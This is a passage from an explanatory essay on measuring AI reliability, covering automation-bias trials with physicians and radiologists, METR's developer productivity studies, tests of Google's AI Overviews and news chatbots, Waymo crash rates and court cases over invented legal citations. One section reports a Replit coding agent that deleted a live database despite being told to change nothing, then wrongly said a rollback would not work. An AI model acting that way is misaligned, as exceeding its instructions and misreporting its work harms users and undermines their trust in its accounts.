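An average improvement can hide serious harm in the cases where the AI is wrong. To measure that harm, researchers can plant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

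Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The flawed advice probably lowered scores in the affected cases by more than these averages suggest. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

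The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of training. Because every physician had taken the course and no group worked without AI, it doesn't show whether the course helped or whether physicians would have done better without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion*, by Dratsch and colleagues, reports a larger effect among radiologists. In their experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, it was 82.3% and 45.5%.

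Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 30% or 50% of cases, so these experiments measure how people react to errors and not how much harm a real tool does. The overall effect also depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often it corrects its users. Three studies from 2026 counted both kinds of change:

- *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI.
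- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer written questions, then see an AI system's answer and sources, and revise their own answer if they wished.
- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, before and after they saw an AI estimate.

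| | Decisions with AI | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung samples | 5,264 | 477 (9.1%) | 32 (0.6%) |
| Dermatology questions | 736 | 110 (14.9%) | 23 (3.1%) |
| Tumour cells | 560 | 29 (5.2%) | 38 (6.8%) |

The lung tool corrected about 15 answers for each one that went wrong, while the tumour-cell advice did slightly more harm than good, so no general claim that AI helps or misleads doctors fits both. The percentages in the last column look small because they include all the cases in which the AI was right and could hardly mislead anyone. Among the dermatology physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, 35% gave up their answer.

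The dermatology study also tested a common remedy, showing the AI's sources so that users can check them. When the AI was wrong and physicians thought none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. They also accepted correct advice much more often when a source seemed to support it (76.9% of cases, compared with 34%). Sources helped physicians sort good advice from bad in most cases, but made some of the wrong answers more convincing. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so a persuasive wrong answer may have made its sources look supportive. All 46 physicians made their second attempt with AI, so some of their overall improvement, from 70.8% to 82.6%, could have come from thinking again.

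All of these experiments were short. A doctor who uses one tool for a year might learn where it tends to fail, or might stop checking it, and a session of six cases in 75 minutes can't show which is more likely.

### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' expectations with results in a trial at METR, the organisation behind the time horizons. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor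 with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The table converts the results into the time needed for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Programmers' prediction | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

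The programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. That measurement comes mainly from the times they themselves wrote down after each task. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was about AI, not about estimating time in general.

Unreliable output was probably one cause of the delay. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues also think that AI helped less because the programmers already knew their projects very well, and that it performed worse because the code was large and had unwritten rules. They warn against relying on any single explanation, because 16 people are too few to separate the causes. Some participants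 said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster.

The result is not a good guide to programming in general. In earlier experiments, programmers finished artificial tasks, such as writing a simple web server, up to 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues thought better models might soon speed up their own participants too.

That has probably happened. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.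 The programmers could therefore partly predict where AI would help, even if they exaggerated how much.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and those are likely to be the tasks on which AI saves the most time. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

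People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. The survey and the second trial covered different people and different tools, so the true speed-up could lie almost anywhere between their results. To narrow this range, METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. Using the same tasks would stop people from holding back tasks they want to do with AI, but it would also make the trial more like a benchmark.

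## Measurements of AI systems in public use

Outsiders have two main ways to measure how often an AI product fails after its launch. They can ask it questions and mark the answers, or they can count the failures that happen in ordinary use. Counting failures better reflects what users experience, but it requires a record of the failures and published figures on how much people use the product. Outsiders have no record of failures for Google's search summaries, so the best-known measurement of them uses a ready-made set of questions.

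### Google's AI Overviews

At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi tested these summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews, with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and compared its answer with OpenAI's answer. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran the 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

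The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. The linked sources did not fully support 37% of the correct overviews in October and 56% in February. By these figures, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, even if it got other facts wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the right age at which Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death. If the question asked only for his age, that overview counted as correct. The standard for full support was stricter, because the cited passages had to back every claim in the overview. When Oumi counted individual claims instead, 67% had support. Oumi also had to assume that Gemini had read only the cited passages and their page titles and addresses, so some "unsupported"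 claims may have had support further down the same page.

An overview could also link to the right page and still give a wrong answer. One linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, which reproduces part of the newspaper's article, gives the estimate that many headlines repeated: Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is simple. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million.

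This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on SimpleQA questions. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumes instead that half of searches produce one, which halves the result. The last two rows of the table are illustrations rather than estimates.

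| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 50% | 3% | 9 million |
| 20% | 1% | 1 million |

Even the last row gives a very large number, so someone deciding whether to believe an overview needs the percentage instead.

Oumi's test can't show how often overviews appear, because when a search didn't produce one, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times. A person who typed the same question once might have seen only ordinary links. If Google tends to leave out low-confidence overviews, the retries also raised the measured error rate above the rate users see.

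Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second point is clearly right. Many people use Google to find a shop or a website, while SimpleQA consists of tricky questions, and OpenAI included each one only after at least one AI model had got it wrong. Selecting questions this way makes a benchmark harder than everyday work.

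The effect may be smaller than it sounds, though. OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without internet access, and a fact that is hard to remember can be easy to look up. Chandler reports that in Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong on 28% of queries but was more accurate when it could use the search engine. Real searches can also be harder than SimpleQA questions, for example when the facts changed last week. So 9% could be too high or too low for the questions people actually ask.

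Because the test's answer key contains wrong answers, Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has checked answers. Oumi replies that Gemini models' accuracy on the two versions differs by no more than about three percentage points. Though small as a difference in accuracy, three points is a third of the 9% error rate.

Another weakness is that AI models did the marking and people checked only a small sample of it. One model judged whether each overview was correct, and a second, Oumi's own HallOumi++, judged whether the sources supported it. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi++ had no false positives and about 3% false negatives. (Since 3% of 25 is less than one, Oumi was presumably counting claims, not whole overviews.) A check this small can't rule out a moderate error rate, but HallOumi++ would have to be wrong very often to account for all of the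 56%. Oumi also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools for building models like HallOumi and advertises them in its account of the test.

The Decoder points out that nobody compared the overviews with ordinary search results. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether an error rate of 9% is higher or lower than the rate for people who answer the same questions by reading the top few links.

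Users seldom make that comparison themselves. Chandler cites a Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary clicked a link inside it only 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% for people who saw no summary. Very few users therefore opened the sources that would have let them check the summary, but this doesn't prove that they believed it, since some may have wanted only a quick answer to a trivial question.

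### Chatbots' answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, used human markers instead. Its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test it ran with 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, including the BBC. In May and June 2025, they put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and the broadcasters' journalists marked the answers. The full set had over 3,000 questions, but the main percentages come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters used.

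| What counts as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| A significant problem with sources | 31% |
| A significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| A significant lack of context | 14% |

A journalist could accurately report that chatbots get the news wrong four times in five or one time in five, depending on which row of the table they used. The 20% figure is closest to what most people mean by a wrong answer, since it covers false facts and inaccurate quotations. The 45% figure also includes answers that may have been true but had no source, or had a source that didn't support them.

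The definition matters even more when comparing products. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other chatbot. But 72% of its answers had a significant problem with sources, while all four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Someone who wanted links to check therefore had good reason to avoid Gemini, but the accuracy rates gave little reason to prefer any of the four.

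Markers also had to decide how serious each mistake was. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience", but according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The EBU lists both as accuracy problems, though few readers would consider them equally serious.

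The choice of questions also affects the average. Not counting problems with sources, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The same chatbots would have had a lower average if they had been asked more questions about sport and fewer about trade.

The audit at least used questions that audiences had really asked, which makes them more realistic than SimpleQA's. However, the broadcasters added an instruction to use their own material where possible. Few members of the public would do this, and it may have created extra problems with sources if a chatbot struggled to find a suitable article. The broadcasters also want AI companies to credit them more prominently, and are asking regulators to step in. That interest could have influenced closer judgements,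 though it doesn't cast doubt on the mistake about the pope. Nobody marked news summaries written by people in the same way, so the audit doesn't show how far chatbots fall short of them.

The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. In its own results, significant problems of any kind fell from 51% of answers to 37% between the two rounds. Problems with accuracy fell from 31% to 25%, but this difference could be due to chance because the rounds had only 362 and 237 answers. The comparison may understate the improvement, since the BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round and free ones in the second.

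The chatbots also refused questions less often in the larger test (0.5%) than in the BBC's first round (3%). The EBU left refusals out of its percentages, so a chatbot could have improved its score by declining questions it was likely to get wrong. Error rates are easier to interpret alongside refusal rates.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. The 45% therefore applies to chatbots from mid-2025, and people who quote it as a current figure are assuming that the rate hasn't changed.

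Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and published the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent.

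*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that, unlike Oumi's, compared chatbots with search engines. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked both about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did less well. Because the questions were designed to draw out errors, the results don't give an error rate for ordinary news, but they suggest that a chatbot with obvious faults can still be better than what its users would otherwise consult.

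### A hospital alarm that missed two cases in three

Professional tools can also do well in their makers' tests and badly afterwards. Mondal and Bhardwaj review such cases, including the Epic sepsis model, which warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They report that the model had done well in internal validation and was in wide use when Wong and colleagues published an independent evaluation in 2021. In that evaluation, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it sent alerts about 18% of patients.

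Suppose 7 in every 100 patients have sepsis. The model would find about 2 of them and miss 5. If it sent alerts about 18 patients, 16 would be false. A nurse who received the alerts would soon notice that most were wrong, but could not tell from them how many cases the model had missed. Finding those cases requires checking the records of patients who never triggered an alert.

Doctors may have recognised many of the cases the model missed, so the 67% doesn't mean that two-thirds of patients with sepsis went untreated. The result is also limited evidence about AI today, because the model was an older kind of system that only predicted risk. It is still a good example of why a hospital should check a tool on its own patients, including those the tool doesn't flag.

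### Driverless-car crashes per million miles

Driverless taxis are easier to measure, because crashes leave evidence and people drive on the same streets. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four American cities for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 crashes of the kind people report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

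A crash count without the mileage can make a system look less safe even when its crash rate is falling. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

The hardest part of the comparison was deciding which incidents to count. For most of this period, American rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a scrape, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered yes, maybe or no, and counted "yes" and "maybe" together. Readers can use their published figures to work out how other choices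 would have changed the result.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row unfairly compares Waymo's scratches with crashes that people thought worth reporting. But it shows how much the results depend on three researchers' judgement of short, often vague descriptions.

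They consider their method cautious, since the reports mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they marked "yes". But the reports also mention it in 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of the much larger group marked "no". Across all companies, about 180 crashes had some reported police involvement, more than the 159 marked "yes" or "maybe". These figures don't show that the method is cautious, though it isn't necessarily too lenient, because police can attend a crash without filing a report. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate about 64% below that of human drivers.

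The human crash rate used for comparison also has problems. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix (1.1 against 4.63 crashes per million miles) but 35% lower in San Francisco (1.56 against 2.4). The human rate differed much more between the two cities than Waymo's did. Compared with Phoenix's human drivers, Waymo's San Francisco cars would have had a 66% lower crash rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in what gets reported to the police may explain the San Francisco result.

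Waymo's cars also drove in easier conditions in some respects. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways, which the driverless cars didn't use at the time, but 48% of Waymo's crashes still happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. They couldn't adjust for this difference because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate, but about half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate regardless of how well they drive. The lower rate still benefits the public, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cause additional crashes.

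Streetsblog USA mainly objects that human drivers set far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", but they defend the average as a description of how people actually drive. It is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing typical drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce crashes. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo taxi needs a stricter comparison, because they are already safer than the average driver. Some of Shariff and colleagues' participants demanded a very safe car because they believed this about themselves.

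None of Waymo's crashes in the study killed anyone, but this is weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. By the rule of three, their true rate could have been nearly three times the human rate.

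By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. These are the company's own figures, but the 82% is close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found independently for earlier years.

The rates behind the two percentages differ, however. Waymo's figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.8 for human drivers, compared with 0.28 and 1.49 in the IIHS study. One likely reason is that Waymo's researchers added an estimate of the crashes that people don't report. Either method can give a fair comparison if it treats Waymo's cars and human drivers alike, but combining rates from the two would be unfair. Waymo's own rate for its cars is 54% below the IIHS rate for human drivers,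 while the IIHS rate for Waymo's cars is 93% below Waymo's estimate for human drivers.

These findings cover only Waymo. Cruise, a rival that stopped running driverless cars in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard. Nobody can tell whether its cars were safer than Waymo's, because American rules don't require companies to publish their mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily. IIHS warns that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Reading every report by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow.

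Most of these disputes don't arise with hurricane forecasts, because a forecast gives a place and a time that anyone can compare with the storm's actual path within days. Forecasters can score AI and conventional models on the same storms and publish the average error in miles across all forecasts, whether or not they caused trouble.

### Failures that nobody records

The company that runs an AI product usually holds the best data on it. Google can see how often AI Overviews appear and what people type next. Oumi had to disguise its software as an ordinary browser to get past Google's checks for automated traffic, and it could only assume what text Gemini had read. Outsiders can still run useful tests, but they can't easily draw a random sample of real searches, which they would need to estimate how often users see a wrong answer.

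Some errors don't show up even in Google's own data. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Someone who read it would have had no reason to complain or search again, so the search would have looked like a success to Google. A lawyer can easily check whether a court case cited by a legal research tool exists, but is much less likely to notice that the tool has left out a relevant case.

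Errors that people report are not a fair sample of all errors. If an AI invoice reader enters a total that is too low, the supplier will soon ask for the rest of the money. If it enters one that is too high, the supplier may say nothing. A company that counted only complaints would miss many of the mistakes that cost it money. To find those, it would have to check a random sample of paid invoices against the originals.

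## Incidents and legal cases about accuracy

A report of one bad failure proves that the failure is possible, and a detailed report also explains how it happened, who relied on the tool and why nobody caught the mistake in time. It can't show how often the tool fails, because the case doesn't come from a random sample and nobody knows how many other people used the tool without trouble.

### What people conclude from one failure or one success

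In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent 12 days building software with an AI agent from Replit. He had told it not to change anything, but it deleted his live database, then told him a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

Lemkin's ban was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating live databases from those used for development. With that separation, an agent that made the same mistake should destroy only a development copy. Masad also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing the software. Replit could learn from a single incident that the databases needed separating, without knowing how often the agent failed.

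The agent's own explanation is less informative, because a language model can write a plausible admission of error whether or not it describes the real cause. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent as admitting "a catastrophic error in judgment", but the agent had also been wrong about the rollback.

Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again. That may be a sensible decision for a customer whose business depends on the database, but his experience doesn't show that coding agents are useless, because one incident can't establish how often they fail. If an agent deleted a live database once in every 100,000 sessions, and people ran a million sessions a month, ten people a month would have a story like Lemkin's. If it did so once in every 100 sessions, 10,000 people would.

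A British prosecutor cited a non-existent case in the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search (guestposter, 2026). The incident supports the conclusion that nobody should cite a case found in an AI answer without reading it. The blogger generalises too far in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* by calling the technology "entirely unreliable".

People make the opposite mistake when they see a tool work once and assume it always will. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. This mistake gets less attention because correct answers are rarely news. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that chatbots still encourage people to assume that polished answers are correct. It also cites a study in which service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly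 because no one was paying attention to the errors. In a workplace like that, unchecked answers look like successes even when they are wrong.

Collections of incidents don't solve the problem, because their entries may be wrong and aren't comparable. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, says that Lemkin's data loss was permanent. An AI system wrote that text. The monitor also has a single entry for all the errors in Google's search summaries, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily*, so counting entries would give one deleted database the same weight as millions of wrong answers a day.

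A few incidents include a small test of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe a New York City government chatbot, meant to help businesses, that consistently gave them illegal advice. Ten journalists asked it the same question and got different answers, all incorrect. If those were ten independent attempts, the chatbot probably got that question wrong at least 74% of the time (0.74¹⁰ is about 5%). This estimate covers only one question, which the journalists may have picked because they expected the chatbot to get it wrong. Business owners had more reason than usual to believe the answers, since they came from the city that enforces many of the rules.

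### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Other professionals have since made the same mistake, although the programmer Simon Willison had hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" them against it (*AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It had an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

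The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models. But part of it may disappear as he finds more of this year's decisions. These 1,390 cases and the 712 account for only about 2,100 of the 2,334. The other 230 or so are probably older decisions that he found later.

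Even a complete count of cases would not give an error rate, because it would not show how many filings used AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers in general are using AI more while the number of cases falls, the risk per AI-assisted filing has fallen faster than the count. Charlotin himself says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

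The database also can't show which tool is worst. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, looked at the 587 American entries that involved a lawyer in October. In 466 of them, the tool was unidentified or the court had only implied that someone used AI. Only 116 of the 587 led to a professional sanction. The figure of 2,334 is not a count of punished lawyers, because many entries concern people without a lawyer and some record only a warning.

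The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) also warns about the limits of his own list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. People representing themselves account for 64% of its entries and lawyers for 18%, but he says these figures don't show which group makes more errors. Some entries are only suspected cases of AI use. Measuring an error rate requires direct tests, such as a 2025 study that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research products.

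Individual cases are better evidence of how invented citations get past several people. *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, concerns a California immigration firm that filed a brief citing two non-existent cases. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the firm's legal arguments. The firm banned AI and told these writers to check their own citations, but the lawyers who reviewed the briefs didn't normally check the citations again. The government's lawyers didn't point out the invented cases in their reply.

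One of the firm's lawyers noticed the problem with the citations while preparing for the hearing. The firm then told the court that they were typing errors and offered two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the argument. At the hearing, the lawyer repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI, then conceded that someone might have. The court suspended him and the firm's managing lawyer from practising before it for six months, largely because of these false statements. Their clients had already won the appeal, so the invented citations didn't mean the clients' case was weak.

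The judges said that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a brief with invented cases, whoever or whatever invented them, and stressed that they weren't punishing the use of AI. They also worry about AI tools citing real cases for points those cases don't support. Finding these errors often requires reading the case closely, and the judges say they are common even with newer models that invent fewer cases. Part of the fall in Charlotin's figures could therefore be a shift towards mistakes that courts are less likely to notice.

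Other courts have also blamed the people who failed to check. In June 2026 a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a dispute in which both sides had cited invented cases, Steptoe reports. A New York lawyer told an appeal court that 90% of his citations were accurate, but the court still fined him $5,000 for the 23 that were fake, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Anyone with access to court records can check whether a case exists, so a 90% success rate is harder to defend here than it might be for a hard prediction. At least one state has changed its court rules to require this check, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

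Judges can also use invented citations. Charlotin lists a Georgia murder case, *Payne v. State*, in which he attributes invented citations to both the prosecutor and the judge. In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back.

### Accuracy claims that officials challenged

Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or AI had written a text, and advertised it as over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, alleged that the company lacked reliable evidence for this. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) says the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing content. In testing, the model correctly classified about 53% of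 non-academic text written by AI.

The legal document describes the 53% as the share of AI-written texts that Workado's tool recognised, which is its sensitivity. In a press release, the FTC called the same figure the tool's accuracy on "general-purpose content". The document doesn't give the tool's specificity, so it doesn't show whether the tool did better than a coin toss or how often it wrongly labelled human writing as AI-written.

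Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the final order, from August 2025, the company can make accuracy claims, including 98%, only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must also keep that evidence.

The dispute over Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, involves a much bolder claim and less public evidence. Its software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General objected to the company's advertised "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", and said at least four major hospitals in the state were using its products. The state called the figure "likely inaccurate" but gave no measured rate, so its finding is weaker than the FTC's.

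Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the claimed rate applies to whole summaries, at most about 54 of them should contain a severe error. By the rule of three, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and find no severe errors to support the claim.

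It is also unclear from the quoted figure what the 100,000 are. If they were sentences, and a typical summary had 20, the claim would allow a severe error in one summary out of 5,000, or about 1,080 summaries in total. A doctor would also need to know which errors count as "severe".

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces either to state clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The settlement involved no payment. Pieces denies wrongdoing, stands by its error rate and told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Without a published test, outsiders can't tell whether the error rate is accurate.

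Companies that sell AI to lawyers have made similar claims. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin reviewed their marketing and found that most of the main vendors had overstated how well they had dealt with hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

### The legal presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission.

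The presumption helped to convict innocent people in the Post Office scandal. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, had to use Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, and its bugs could make money appear to be missing. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the system. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

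The firm counts 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the average rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Either subpostmasters had become far less honest, the new system was catching thefts that the old accounts had hidden, or the system was wrong. Someone had to examine the software to find out which. Each defendant saw mainly their own accounts, while the Post Office and Fujitsu could see the pattern. Yet the presumption left defendants to produce evidence of a fault.

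PROBabLE Futures, a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argue that the prosecution and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. They also want prosecutors to treat the known errors of probabilistic systems as evidence that could help the defence. A language model can give a false answer while the computer runs as designed, so showing that the machine was "operating correctly" would be weak evidence that its output was true.

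The government has replied that the Horizon convictions came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that a new rule would not stop people from misleading a court. That is a fair point, but a prosecutor who had to show that the software works would at least have to ask someone about its faults. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* also reports the government's concern that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. One possible compromise is to treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates.

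In January 2025, the UK Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Starmer government, which published it, ended in 2026. That September, the official page still listed the call as closed, and no response seems to have appeared.

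## How reliability should be reported

The dispute over Pieces Technologies' error rate shows why a buyer needs a figure with a clear meaning and enough detail about the test to judge or repeat it. For the invoice reader, the figure and the detail fit on half a page.

### A statement for the invoice reader

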